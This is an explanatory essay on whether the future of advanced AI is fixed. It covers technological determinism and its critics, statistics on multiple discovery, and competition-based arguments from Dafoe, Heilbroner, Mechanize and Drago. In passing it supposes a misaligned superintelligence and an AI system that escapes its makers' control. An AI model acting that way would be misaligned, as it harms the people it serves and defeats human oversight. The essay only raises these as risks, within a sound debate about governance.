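# Is the Course of Advanced AI Already Fixed, and Can Builders Steer It?

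## What does it mean to say that the future of AI is fixed?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that otherwise requires human thought. People who write about its future disagree about how much of that future anyone can still choose. Some think powerful AI will arrive in roughly one form whatever companies, governments or voters decide. Others think people steer technology by choosing what to build and what not to build. The debate is older than computers, and historians and philosophers have also had it about the bicycle and the electric light. Much of their vocabulary applies to AI.

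"Advanced AI" means systems near the limit of what is technically possible that can do a broad range of work that used to need a skilled person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at almost every mental task. A model has open weights when its developer publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run or change the model.

In December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They often complete software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or longer. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail by some months. In November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Anthropic's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem open since 1859 ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding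 AI, November 2026).

### Determinism, inevitability and fatalism

Writers on AI often confuse four ideas. The broadest is causal determinism, which is roughly the idea that earlier events and conditions, together with the laws of nature, necessitate everything that happens, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Determinism*. If determinism is true, a tossed coin that landed heads could not have landed any other way, given exactly how it was flicked and the exact state of the air. Experts disagree about whether determinism is true and about what it would mean for human action, but the dispute over AI can proceed without settling either question. If determinism holds, it holds for everything, so a treaty against large models would be just as determined as the models, and the decisions of engineers and ministers would still be among the causes of what happened.

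Inevitability differs from determinism. An outcome is inevitable if it occurs on every realistic path. A snowman in an English garden will be gone by July, whether children knock it over or rain melts it first, and this is true even if physics turns out to be full of chance. The coin's fall may be determined, but heads was never inevitable, because a slightly harder flick would have changed the result. A claim of inevitability must specify both an outcome and a period, since a snowman that is certain to be gone by July might still be there on Tuesday. "AI is inevitable" specifies neither, so no one can check it yet.

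Fatalism is the view that an outcome will happen whatever anyone does, so effort is pointless, though the word has other uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Fatalism* notes that in ordinary speech the word means resignation, while philosophers usually use it to mean that we are powerless to do anything except what we actually do. Craig (1998), in *Fatalism*, describes the version in which human action has no influence on events and judges it barely coherent on its face.

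The ancient Greeks had an argument, known as the Idle Argument, that seeing a doctor when you are ill is futile. If you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you see a doctor, and if you are fated not to recover, you won't either way. One or the other is fated, so seeing a doctor is pointless. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover *as a result of* seeing the doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy endorses this reply, though it adds that philosophers still find it hard to say exactly where some versions of the argument go wrong. Chrysippus's reply applies to AI with little change. If the technology turns out to be safe, that may be because a great many people worked on making it safe.

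Another argument for fatalism starts from true predictions. Suppose that in 1900 one person says a sea battle will take place on 1 January 2100 and another denies it. One of them is already right, so it can seem that nobody after 1900 could change the outcome. Aristotle, on one reading, avoided this conclusion by denying that either statement was true yet. A less drastic reply is that a prediction can be true because of what happens later. Someone who said in 1972 that the racehorse Red Rum would win the next year's Grand National was right because of what the horse went on to do, and nobody thinks this made the victory unavoidable. Similarly, if a forecast that AI will do most office work by 2035 proves correct, that won't show that the outcome was unavoidable.

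Nor does inevitability bring fatalism with it. Everyone dies, and it still matters when and of what.

### Technological determinism and its critics

Technological determinism is the view that technology develops by its own logic, shapes society, or both, with little room for human choice. A person can easily believe one of these claims without the other. A parent might believe both, saying that smartphones were bound to come once touchscreens and small batteries existed, and that they then ended conversation at dinner.

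The view also has stronger and weaker versions. Paragas and Lin (2016), in *Organizing and reframing technological determinism*, report the usual division between hard determinism, which holds that technology is a sufficient or necessary condition of social change, and soft determinism, which holds that it is a key factor that may help bring change about. Few people have reason to dispute the soft version. The researcher danah boyd (2024), in *Resisting Deterministic Thinking*, objects to the hard version, arguing that both enthusiasts and critics of AI reason in the form "if x, then y", when a new technology only makes some futures more likely than others. A bridge does this for a city and chemotherapy does it for a patient, but neither determines what happens. boyd also rejects the opposite view that anything could happen.

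The political scientist Bruce Bimber pointed out in *Karl Marx and the Three Faces of Technological Determinism* (1990) that writers use "technological determinism" to mean at least three different things. On the norm-based account, technology seems to run itself because a society has come to judge it only by efficiency and productivity. A hospital fits this description if it buys a diagnostic model because the model lowers the cost per patient, and discusses nothing else. But on this account the course of technology depends on a society's attitudes, which can in principle change, just as the hospital's board could decide to discuss more than cost.

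The law-like account, which Bimber called nomological, holds that the present state of technology and the laws of nature allow only one course of development, and that societies adapt to each step whatever their culture or wishes. The economist Robert Heilbroner's 1967 essay *Do Machines Make History?* comes close to this view, implying that two civilisations with no contact would make much the same inventions in much the same order. Bimber thought the law-like account was the only one of these that deserves to be called technological determinism, because in it technology itself drives change and history can take only one course.

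The unintended-consequences account starts from the fact that inventors cannot foresee or control what their inventions will do. Tim Berners-Lee, who invented the World Wide Web, wrote in 1999 of a future with more harmony and understanding. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) contrasts that hope with the scams, fabrications and state surveillance that followed. This history shows a loss of control, but it does not show that the web could have developed in only one way. Much of the worry about AI is also about losing control. A person can believe that developers do not control what they are making and also believe that they could have made something else, or can still stop.

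The opposing school, the social construction of technology, holds that groups of people settle what a technology becomes. Pinch and Bijker developed this view through the history of the bicycle in their 1984 paper, *The social construction of facts and artefacts*. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes* explains that many different machines had an equal claim to the name in the late nineteenth century, and the task is to explain how one of them became "the bicycle". The analyst first identifies the groups for whom the machine meant something. For the high-wheeled Ordinary of the 1870s, *The Social Construction of Technology as a Heuristics for Research* lists producers, young athletic riders, women cyclists and people who opposed cycling altogether. The athletes saw the machine as a test of nerve, while others saw it as a hazard. Pinch and Bijker call this difference in meaning "interpretative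 flexibility", and they use "closure" for the process that ends the disagreement.

The air-filled tyre is an example of closure. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a set of university lecture notes on the case, few people liked the tyre at first because it was ugly and hard to engineer. John Boyd Dunlop offered it as a cure for vibration, which did not bother sporting cyclists, but it won them over because it made them faster. The tyre succeeded by solving a different problem from the one Dunlop had in mind, and after 1898 riders took both it and the diamond-shaped frame for granted.

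Most scholars now side with the constructionists. Tudge and Schmitt (2026) write in *Acting Upon Us* that science and technology studies has conclusively rejected determinism. As early as 1998, *Prophets of Inevitability*, a column in MIT Technology Review, reported that historians and sociologists found talk of inevitability laughable. Determinism still prevails in public debate. Technology and Society cites the example of US senator Bernie Sanders, who speaks of AI as an outside force acting on society, to which people can only respond.

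The scholars' argument is narrower than it sounds, though, because everyone in the bicycle story was already arguing about bicycles. The case shows people settling which kind of bicycle to have, but leaves open whether a Victorian society with different tastes would have had none. Paragas and Lin also report Schroeder and Ling's complaint that constructionist studies stay so close to particular settings that it is hard to draw general conclusions from them. Even *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which faults determinist scenarios for neglecting institutions and interests, grants that they identify hard constraints that will almost certainly apply, such as the physical and energy limits on AI systems.

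### Five questions about any technology

We can split the dispute into five questions: whether a technology comes, when, in what order relative to others, in what form, and under whose control. Answering one leaves the others largely open, as electric light shows.

By the late 1870s, some kind of electric lamp was close to inevitable. Joseph Swan in England and Thomas Edison in the United States each showed a working carbon-filament lamp within about a year of the other, and other inventors were working on the same thing. But this did not determine when people would be able to use one. Most American farms had no electricity supply until after the federal government began lending money for power lines in the 1930s.

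The order of developments was open too. Zimmerman (2026), in an essay for Palladium Magazine, observes that the light bulb developed alongside the electric utility and many of the first appliances. Agreed safety rules came later. Edison's Pearl Street power station in New York opened in 1882, but the first national electrical code in the United States dates from 1897. If the code had come first, Americans would have had the same lamps and probably fewer fires.

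Electrification could take different forms. Edison backed direct current but lost to George Westinghouse, who sold alternating current. According to the MIT Technology Review column, household refrigerators run on electric motors rather than gas because of the electric power industry's influence over consumers, not technical necessity. Ownership also varied by city. Chicago and London both had electric light, but in the early twentieth century one private company came to supply Chicago, while dozens of separate companies and borough councils supplied London.

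Zimmerman describes technologies as branches of a "tech tree", in which each invention depends on earlier ones, and adds that a choice at a fork can redirect everything after it. The tree restricts what can come next, as determinists argue, but it does not fix which branch people will take or who will own the resulting technology. So a person may be certain that superintelligence will come this century and still care very much whether it comes in 2030 or 2060, before or after good defences against cyberattack, and under one government's control or with open weights.

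Keeping the questions separate also helps us avoid mistaking people for fatalists. Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compare three camps: people who fear that AI will wipe out humanity, accelerationists who want advanced AI sooner, and critics concerned with present harms such as surveillance and bias. They conclude that each camp treats the path of AI as predetermined, but their own evidence does not support that conclusion well. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, their example of the first camp, expects disaster if anyone builds a misaligned superintelligence, meaning one whose goals conflict with human welfare, so it wants governments to halt or strictly regulate development. It treats the consequences of building such a system as fixed, but firmly believes that people can decide whether to build it. The Distributed AI Research Institute, their example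 of the critics, defends a right to refuse harmful systems outright.

Oldenburg and Papyshev are more persuasive on how belief in a fixed future can help to fix it. They cite a study by Bareis and Katzenbach of AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable, and Bareis and Katzenbach argue that such promises produce lock-in, because money already spent creates pressure for a return. Héder (2021), in *AI and the resurrection of Technological Determinism*, also uses "lock-in" for the power of a few actors to force later generations onto one technological path. A future fixed in that way was open until particular people fixed it.

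### The dispute since 2023

The current round of the debate began in October 2023, when the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, a call for faster technological progress with few restraints. In November, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, responded with "My techno-optimism", which shared much of Andreessen's enthusiasm but argued that people should choose the direction of progress as well as its speed. Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate all work, stated the opposite view most bluntly in its October 2025 essay *The future of AI is already written*.

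In 2026 the argument turned to pace, led by people inside the industry. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported the call. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law requiring laboratories to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause, so he treats the timing of powerful AI as open to choice but does not try to prevent its arrival. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the proposal as "regulatory capture" ("AI leaders beg", Axios, December 2026).

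## Do inventions arrive as soon as they become possible?

In *The future of AI is already written* (2025), Mechanize's three founders, Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil, argue that humanity will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order", and in roughly the same way, whatever people choose now. All three used to work at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, according to *Software Engineer, Mechanize*, a profile of the company by the recruiter Welcome to the Jungle.

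Mechanize builds practice offices for AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks by themselves). An agent gets a mock inbox, a browser, a code editor and a job to do, and earns a reward for doing the job well. *Announcing Mechanize Inc* (2025) estimates that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year and presents that sum as the size of the company's market. Of the three founders, Barnett thought it would take 10 to 20 years to automate all computer work and the other two thought 20 to 30, as The Decoder reported in *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*.

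Their essay compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can delay the water, but they can't keep it from reaching the valley floor. Part of the argument is that competition forces societies to adopt whatever works. The other part is about invention and rests on history.

### The argument from the tech tree

Barnett and colleagues argue that people discover the tech tree rather than design it, since nobody could make a telescope before people knew how to grind lenses. But these dependencies leave much of the order open. If ten inventions all depend on electricity but not on each other, people could make them in more than three million different orders. Luke Drago, co-founder of the AI company Workshop Labs, thinks people can choose which branches to pursue first. In *Technocalvinism*, his reply to the essay by Barnett and colleagues, he gives the example that nobody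 needs bigger arrows to build bigger shields.

The argument therefore depends on evidence that people tend to climb the tree in the same way. The evidence offered is multiple discovery, in which two or more people independently make the same invention or finding. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each worked out how to make aluminium cheaply, without knowing of the other. Both dissolved aluminium oxide in molten cryolite, a mineral, and passed an electric current through it. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in 1937. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers at the US patent office for nearly the same telephone.

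Barnett and colleagues also cite convergence between civilisations as evidence. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the peoples of the Americas had developed separately from those of Europe for more than 10,000 years. Yet the Aztecs, like the Spanish, had irrigation, street grids, currency, dyed cotton, a hereditary nobility and officials who collected taxes. Barnett and colleagues infer that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and they compare this with the camera-like eyes that vertebrates and octopuses evolved separately.

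The resemblances are real, but the differences are just as easy to list. The Inca state governed millions of people without writing in the usual sense, keeping its records on knotted cords. No indigenous society in the Americas smelted iron. Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, claims on the blog The Technium that technologies on separate continents converged on a set order, but much of sub-Saharan Africa went from stone tools to iron without a bronze age. Vertebrate and octopus eyes are also built differently. The nerve fibres of a vertebrate eye run in front of the retina and leave a blind spot where they exit, while those of an octopus eye run behind it and leave none.

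The essay's only example from AI is GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022 and released in 2023. The essay estimates from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that enough computing power to train such a model existed by about 2020. If that is right, GPT-4 came about two years after it became possible.

That two-year gap is a single case, measured from only one of the things GPT-4 needed. Another was the transformer, GPT-4's underlying network design, which Google researchers published in 2017. Drago observes that publishing it did not maximise Google's profit, and that OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return. He thinks choices like these brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can measure that, but the starting date in the estimate did depend on people's choices, since enough chips existed by 2020 partly because people had already decided to spend money on them.

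### Counting multiple discoveries

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of cases like Hall and Héroult's under the title *Are Inventions Inevitable?* According to the website Heleo, they had found 148 and said that further research could extend the list considerably. Robert Merton, another sociologist, had collected 261 by 1961, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining. Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's claim.

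Merton had good reasons for it. The chemist Henry Cavendish left many findings unpublished, and other people later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work, as *Classics in Historiography of Science* recounts. This comes close to an experiment in which someone erases a discovery to see whether it returns, though the return sometimes took decades. Cavendish found the relation between voltage and current that we now call Ohm's law in 1781, and Georg Ohm published it in 1827.

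But Merton was more careful about inevitability than the essay's quotation implies. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which scholars had barely identified. Historians know who made a discovery, but they rarely know how many others worked on the same problem and failed. If it takes twenty competent people to make a solution likely within ten years, and a funding body avoids duplication by funding only one of them, the discovery may not come in that time.

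The lists are also weak evidence because their compilers went looking for multiples. You can't work out the odds of winning a lottery from a list of winners, however long, unless you also know how many people bought tickets.

### What chance alone would produce

In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price found a way to estimate what the lists missed. Suppose 1,000 apples hang on a tree and 1,000 blindfolded people each reach up for one. Some apples get one hand, some get several and some get none. The apples stand for possible inventions and the people for inventors who know nothing of each other.

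Each invention then has one inventor on average, and the actual number follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent chance events. If the average is *m*, the probability that exactly *k* people make a given invention is *m*^*k* × e^(−*m*) / *k*!, where e is about 2.718 and *k*! means 1 × 2 × … × *k*. With *m* = 1, the chance that nobody makes it is 1/e, or about 37%. The table compares the results with the cases on Merton's list.

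| Independent inventors | Expected by chance, out of 1,000 possible inventions | Cases on Merton's list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 368 | cannot appear |
| 1 | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 3 | 6 |
| 6 | 1 | 8 |

In this imaginary world, people make 632 inventions, and 264 of them (42%) have more than one inventor. Another 368 possible inventions, over a third of the total, have never been made. A historian living there would find many cases like Bell and Gray's and might well decide that inventions are inevitable, even though inventions can often have several inventors while many other possible inventions remain unmade.

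The match with Merton's list is good, but Price picked the figure of 1,000 so that the totals would roughly agree, so the only real test is how fast the numbers fall from one row to the next. There are no data for the first two rows. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton repeated the exercise in the late 1970s with a larger collection of 579 multiples and got a good fit with an average of about 0.8, which would leave 449 inventions in every 1,000 unmade. In later versions of the model, inventors can hear of each other's successes, or some inventions are easier than others. These versions give the same pattern of doubles and triples but different numbers of inventions that nobody makes. Since the true number can't be worked out from counts of multiples, the figure of 368 is best read as an illustration.

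The model fits worst in the bottom row of the table. Merton found eight discoveries made by six people each, and chance would produce about one. This is probably because inventors crowd around the problems that look important rather than choosing at random. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 possible inventions are famous problems that average three successful inventors each, and the other 800 are obscure ones that average a quarter of an inventor. By the same formula, people would miss only about 10 of the famous inventions but 623 of the obscure ones.

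The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that count discoveries made only once as well as those made more than once. One is from structural biology, where laboratories deposit their model of a protein in a shared database before they publish, so almost every case of two teams solving the same protein leaves a record. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein found that two teams had solved the same protein in 2.9% of cases. A 1966 survey of scientists implies a similar rate. The rate for American patents is much lower. Over 17 years, the office that settled disputes over who had invented something first decided 1,329 cases, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications, or 0.02%.

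If a project has a 2% to 3% chance each year that somebody else will publish the same result, the chance that nobody has after twenty years is 54% to 67%. But the rate is higher for work that people expect to be valuable. The most popular group of proteins in Hill and Stein's data attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. Clancy supposes that the yearly chance might be 10% for an important idea, which would leave a 12% chance that nobody else discovers it within twenty years.

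The best count for famous inventions is by the writer Brian Potter, in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* (2025). Potter took about 190 major inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for a second, plausibly independent effort at each. Potter found a second effort for 105 of them, and in 72 cases more than one effort succeeded or nearly did. These rates are far above Clancy's but well below what the legal scholar Mark Lemley claims. Lemley's *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* says that almost all significant new technologies have two or more independent inventors at about the same time.

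Potter's definition was generous in that it included workable descriptions nobody could build, such as Julius Lilienfeld's 1926 patent for a kind of transistor, two decades before Bell Labs made one that worked. But failed efforts often leave no record, so some of the other 85 inventions may have had unknown rivals. Potter also started from inventions that exist, and nobody can list the important ones that were never made.

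Clancy describes two periods when modern scientists were also isolated from each other. During the First World War, citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%, and the subjects that scientists on the two sides wrote about drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. After the Iron Curtain fell, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem that had gone unsolved for 20 years to a Soviet colleague, and learned that Soviet scientists had worked extensively on such problems. In both cases, the scientists diverged within a few years, even though they had started with the same body of knowledge, which should have made convergence easy. They diverged mostly in detail, though. Clancy notes that Soviet ideas did not obviously transform American mathematics when they arrived, perhaps because both sides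 had already found the most important results.

### Inventions that came late or not at all

Drago argues against the essay with cases in which a society had what it needed for a technology but did not make or use it. The best case concerns the Aztecs themselves, since Barnett and colleagues name the wheel among the things that separate civilisations invented. Craftsmen in Mesoamerica put wheels on small figures, usually thought to be toys, and the Maya built paved roads, one more than sixty miles long, but nobody there made a cart. The usual explanation is that Mesoamerica had no animals to pull one. Drago answers that people could have pushed handcarts or wheelbarrows, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

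The history of the wheelbarrow complicates this answer. People in the Old World had wheels by about 3500 BC, but the first clear evidence of wheelbarrows comes from China around the second century AD, and Europeans adopted them about a thousand years later. The wheelbarrow is evidently not an obvious idea, so its absence from Mexico is weak evidence that the Aztecs chose to do without it. But the gap of more than three thousand years between the wheel and the wheelbarrow also counts against the essay's claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place.

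Another of Drago's examples is the Antikythera mechanism, a geared device that Greek craftsmen built around the second century BC to predict the movements of the sun and moon. Nobody made anything as complex again until at least the fourteenth century, when European clockmakers began to build astronomical clocks. The clockmakers did return to the same idea after some 1,500 years, so a determinist can accept this example by dropping the claim that inventions arrive quickly once they become possible.

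Roman concrete is better evidence of divergence. The Romans mixed lime with volcanic ash, and the skill largely disappeared with the empire. When builders began using concrete widely again in the nineteenth century, they made it with Portland cement, produced by burning limestone and clay together, and later reinforced it with steel bars. The new concrete served the same purpose but had a different recipe, and engineers have only recently worked out why some Roman harbour walls have lasted so well.

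Drago anticipates the reply that all these technologies, or something like them, arrived eventually, and reasonably objects that a theory with no deadline can never be proved wrong. Historians can test the claim that inventions arrive soon after they become possible, and it is false for wheelbarrows and geared calculators. The claim that they arrive eventually is much safer, but it is of little use to anyone who has to make a decision this decade.

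Other critics of the essay cite movable type. The Chinese artisan Bi Sheng made it from baked clay around 1040, four centuries before Johannes Gutenberg printed with metal type in Germany. European printers needed only a few dozen letters, but Chinese printers needed thousands of different characters, so they often found it easier to carve each page on a wooden block. Movable type was invented twice, which supports Barnett and colleagues' view that the invention would come. But its consequences depended on the local script, so we can't predict a technology's effects just from knowing that it will arrive.

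The same critics argue that a handful of events have outsized effects, so history diverges where the essay predicts it will converge. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged the alarm to be false. A different officer might have helped to start a nuclear war. This is a good argument against the claim that no choice matters, because a nuclear war would have upset any timetable of inventions, but it is weaker when applied to invention in ordinary times. When many people are working on the same problem, losing one of them hardly affects the result. Merton thought that even a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who would together make the same discoveries later.

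### What multiple discovery tells us about AI

Of the five questions, the one about multiple discovery bears most directly on whether a technology arrives. Building systems that can do most office work is an extreme case of a famous problem, since several rich companies in the United States and China are trying to do it. If any one of them closed tomorrow, the others would probably still build such systems. The companies read each other's papers and hire each other's staff, so their results are not independent in the way that Hall's and Héroult's were, but this makes any one company easier to replace.

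Multiple discovery is evidence about what happens when one company decides to leave a field, but not about what happens when governments enforce an agreement that everyone stop. Héroult's success shows that the world did not need Hall to get cheap aluminium, but it leaves open whether the world would have got it if both men, and everyone else who was trying, had given up.

The gap between the first inventor and the second has varied widely, from a few hours in Gray's case to 46 years in Ohm's. In a crowded field such as AI, the gap is probably near the short end of that range, but a delay of even two or three years could matter to people trying to prepare for the result.

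We can learn even less from the evidence about the order in which inventions arrive. Two people built a telephone in 1876, but we can't infer from this whether the telephone had to come before the light bulb. In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, a broader essay, Clancy judges that people can probably have a big influence on the timing, sequence and details of technologies, while the major ones tend to turn up eventually. The low rates for obscure work also suggest that people can influence the order. If thousands of people are trying to make AI more capable and a dozen are working on some method of checking what it does, plenty of others could produce the capability advance if its inventor didn't, but there may be no one else to produce the checking method. Money and attention can therefore change which comes first.

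The cases differ on whether an invention takes the same form each time it is invented. Hall and Héroult developed the same process, even choosing the same mineral, but the builders who revived concrete developed a different kind from the Romans'.

Multiple discovery is least informative about who will own an invention. The patent office recorded Bell's application as the fifth item of the day and Gray's filing as the thirty-ninth. Gray had filed only a caveat, a notice of an invention still in progress. Potter relates that Western Union, which owned the rights to Gray's work, fought the Bell company in a lawsuit that cost millions of dollars, and that Bell won in 1879. Americans would have had telephones whoever won, but for years afterwards they had to get them from Bell.

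## Does competition leave societies any choice?

A country can decline to use a machine invented elsewhere, but Barnett and colleagues think no country will be able to decline advanced AI for long, because any that does "will quickly fall far behind the rest of the world". This argument from selection is the strongest one determinists have. Groups that adopt a powerful technology become richer and better armed, and groups that refuse it must eventually copy them or give way, so the technology can spread even if hardly anyone wants it to.

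### From the steam-mill to the gunboat

In *Do Machines Make History?*, Heilbroner (1967) thought steam-mills had to come after hand-mills, partly because nobody could build a useful steam engine until metalworkers could cast large iron cylinders accurately. He traced technology's pressure on society to the market. Once private firms competed to produce goods, market considerations largely governed which machines spread, and technology began to feel like an impersonal force acting on people from outside.

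Heilbroner thought this force had limits. Manufacturers in France, and then independently in England, tried making goods from interchangeable parts, but the method did not catch on in either country for lack of government interest or demand. It succeeded in the United States, where the government supported it and labour was expensive. Heilbroner concluded that determinism is a problem of one period of history, in which technical change is no longer held back but the institutions for guiding it are still rudimentary. A society with stronger institutions would have more choice.

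The political scientist Allan Dafoe developed the military side of the argument in a 2015 article, *On Technological Determinism*. He had started his doctorate at Cornell, in a department that favoured the social construction of technology, where he learned that no serious person believed in determinism. He now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and he explained the argument again in a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

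He distinguishes several claims that people call determinism. The mildest, technological politics, is that people build their aims into things, as the planners of Paris did with long, straight boulevards that helped cavalry reach a riot. Technological momentum is the tendency of large systems to become harder to change as people sink money into them. An American city that has spread out around the car can't easily become walkable. He also includes the unintended-consequences account that Bimber described. The boldest claim is that technology follows long trends that nobody chose. Over the centuries, transport has become faster, buildings taller and materials more durable, and archaeologists generally find simpler societies the deeper they dig.

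Only the claim about trends leaves little room for choice at every stage. People chose to build the boulevards and the first suburbs. But Dafoe suspects that people exaggerate how much early choices matter, because the path a society took was often just the cheaper one.

Dafoe thinks determinists and constructionists disagree largely because they work at different scales. Researchers who study a few engineers closely find arguments, accidents and decisions, while researchers who compare civilisations over centuries find trends. He imagines scientists studying water. Some study the wind and others throw stones, and both groups can explain ripples. Another observer notices that the water is highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss this pattern merely because nobody can yet explain how the Moon affects the water.

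On this view, people can shape a technology over five years within one company while its course stays fixed over two centuries and across the world. People making decisions about AI mostly work at the smaller scale. Dafoe's career fits the theory. He joined DeepMind partly because he thinks a great deal depends on which individuals are present at pivotal moments.

The trends still need an explanation. The historian Lynn White wrote in 1962 that a new device merely opens a door and does not compel anyone to enter. Dafoe replies that military and economic competition does compel people, a theory he calls military-economic adaptationism. People can choose their own tools and customs locally, but a way of life needs resources to survive and spread, so it has to compete economically with others and, sooner or later, withstand an armed neighbour.

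Dafoe's main case is Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603, Japan restricted firearms and had little contact with the outside world. Dafoe goes too far in saying that the Japanese lost the technology, since gunsmiths kept making matchlocks, but the country did fall far behind. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steam-powered warships to demand trade, and promised to come back with more. Within 15 years the shogunate had fallen, and the new government set out to learn all it could about Western industry. By 1905 Japan had beaten Russia in a war.

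Competition eventually left Japan no choice but to industrialise, though only after about two centuries. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that Japan could wait because it was an island, and that a state on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom. So even in Dafoe's clearest example, geography did much to determine when competition forced the change. Japan's response also mattered, because the country kept its independence while European powers colonised much of Asia.

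Britain's electricity supply is a more peaceful example. The historian Thomas Hughes argued that the country's many small local power stations suited British ideas of local democracy, and they lasted until they became too expensive. The First World War exposed the problem, and in 1926 Parliament created the board that built the national grid. In the interview Dafoe dates the change to the Second World War, which is too late.

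Selection is hard to see close up, partly because wars are rare. Dafoe's answer is that people anticipate it. Governments change course before an enemy defeats them, much as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane. But people can anticipate wrongly, so a government can feel forced to respond to a lead its rival doesn't have. In the late 1950s many American politicians believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and this "missile gap" helped to justify a build-up. The Soviet Union turned out to have only a handful of them.

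Selection also requires a first adopter, since no country falls behind for lacking a technology that no other country has. And the technology has to benefit its adopters, or at least not ruin them, so the argument is weakest for a system that might escape its makers' control.

### Must agents replace tools?

Barnett and colleagues apply the argument to the form that AI will take. They compare giving a cleaner a better tool, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm that picks up rubbish, with building a robot that does the whole job. However good the tool is, every room still needs a person, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. They think this holds for virtually every job, and conclude that AI that assists workers will eventually lose out to AI that replaces them.

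The argument gets stronger as the tools improve. If AI does 90% of a job and a person must do the rest, each worker can produce at most ten times as much as before. Automating the last 10% removes that limit, so the better the assistant, the more an employer gains by replacing the person. Making people faster would be one way out, which is part of the appeal of Buterin's proposal to merge humans with AI. But the argument doesn't establish when employers will replace people, and it assumes that customers don't care whether a person is involved. Many parents, for example, would pay extra for a human teacher even if a machine taught just as well.

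Drago has two replies. The first is that very few people can push AI forward, so it matters what they choose to work on. Meta reportedly offered one researcher a billion dollars and had to add another half a billion before he accepted. The second is that Barnett and colleagues end their essay by advertising for software engineers, which would be unnecessary if the future they describe needed no help. The second reply is a little unfair, since a firm can think an outcome certain and still want to be the one that profits from it. The first is better, but it will weaken as AI takes over more of the research, because laboratories will then be able to buy computing power instead of hiring.

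He also replies that a technology that harms people creates a market for its remedy. Workers threatened by automation will pay for tools that keep them employable, and Drago expects these tools to improve quickly because workers outnumber employers. Solar panels similarly became cheap as manufacturers learned from making more of them. He wants builders to start now, because people who have lost their wages can't buy much. Drago has a stake in this too, because Workshop Labs builds AI models that each learn from one person and work only for that person.

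The weakness in this plan is that the employer decides whom to hire. Suppose an agent does a job for $5 an hour and a worker with an excellent AI assistant does it equally well for $40. The worker may badly want a better assistant, but to compete, the pair would have to be eight times as productive as the agent, or the worker would have to accept much lower pay. Drago's tools would work best where people have knowledge that a general model lacks, such as what particular clients want.

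The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson reply differently in their 2023 book *Power and Progress*, arguing that firms often automate without much gain in productivity. A self-checkout till, for example, mostly transfers the cashier's work to the customer. Firms automate anyway, partly because American taxes fall more heavily on wages than on equipment and software, and partly because managers see labour as a cost to cut. Acemoglu and Johnson want governments to change these taxes, fund research into technology that makes workers more useful, and give workers more say in how firms use it.

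This is a good reply to the claim that markets leave no choice, because governments write the rules under which firms compete. It is less effective against Dafoe's argument, because governments also compete. A country that discouraged automation would give up some output if its rivals gained a lot from it, and its policy might last only as long as it could bear the loss.

### Is AI use moving from assistance to automation?

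Anthropic has published figures on this question since February 2025. It sorts conversations with its model Claude into augmentation, in which the person and the model work together, and automation, in which the person hands over the task. The first figures were 57% augmentation and 43% automation, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* reports that automation was becoming more common by September. The change then stalled, with augmentation at 52% of conversations on the Claude.ai website in November 2025 and 53% the following February, according to PPC Land.

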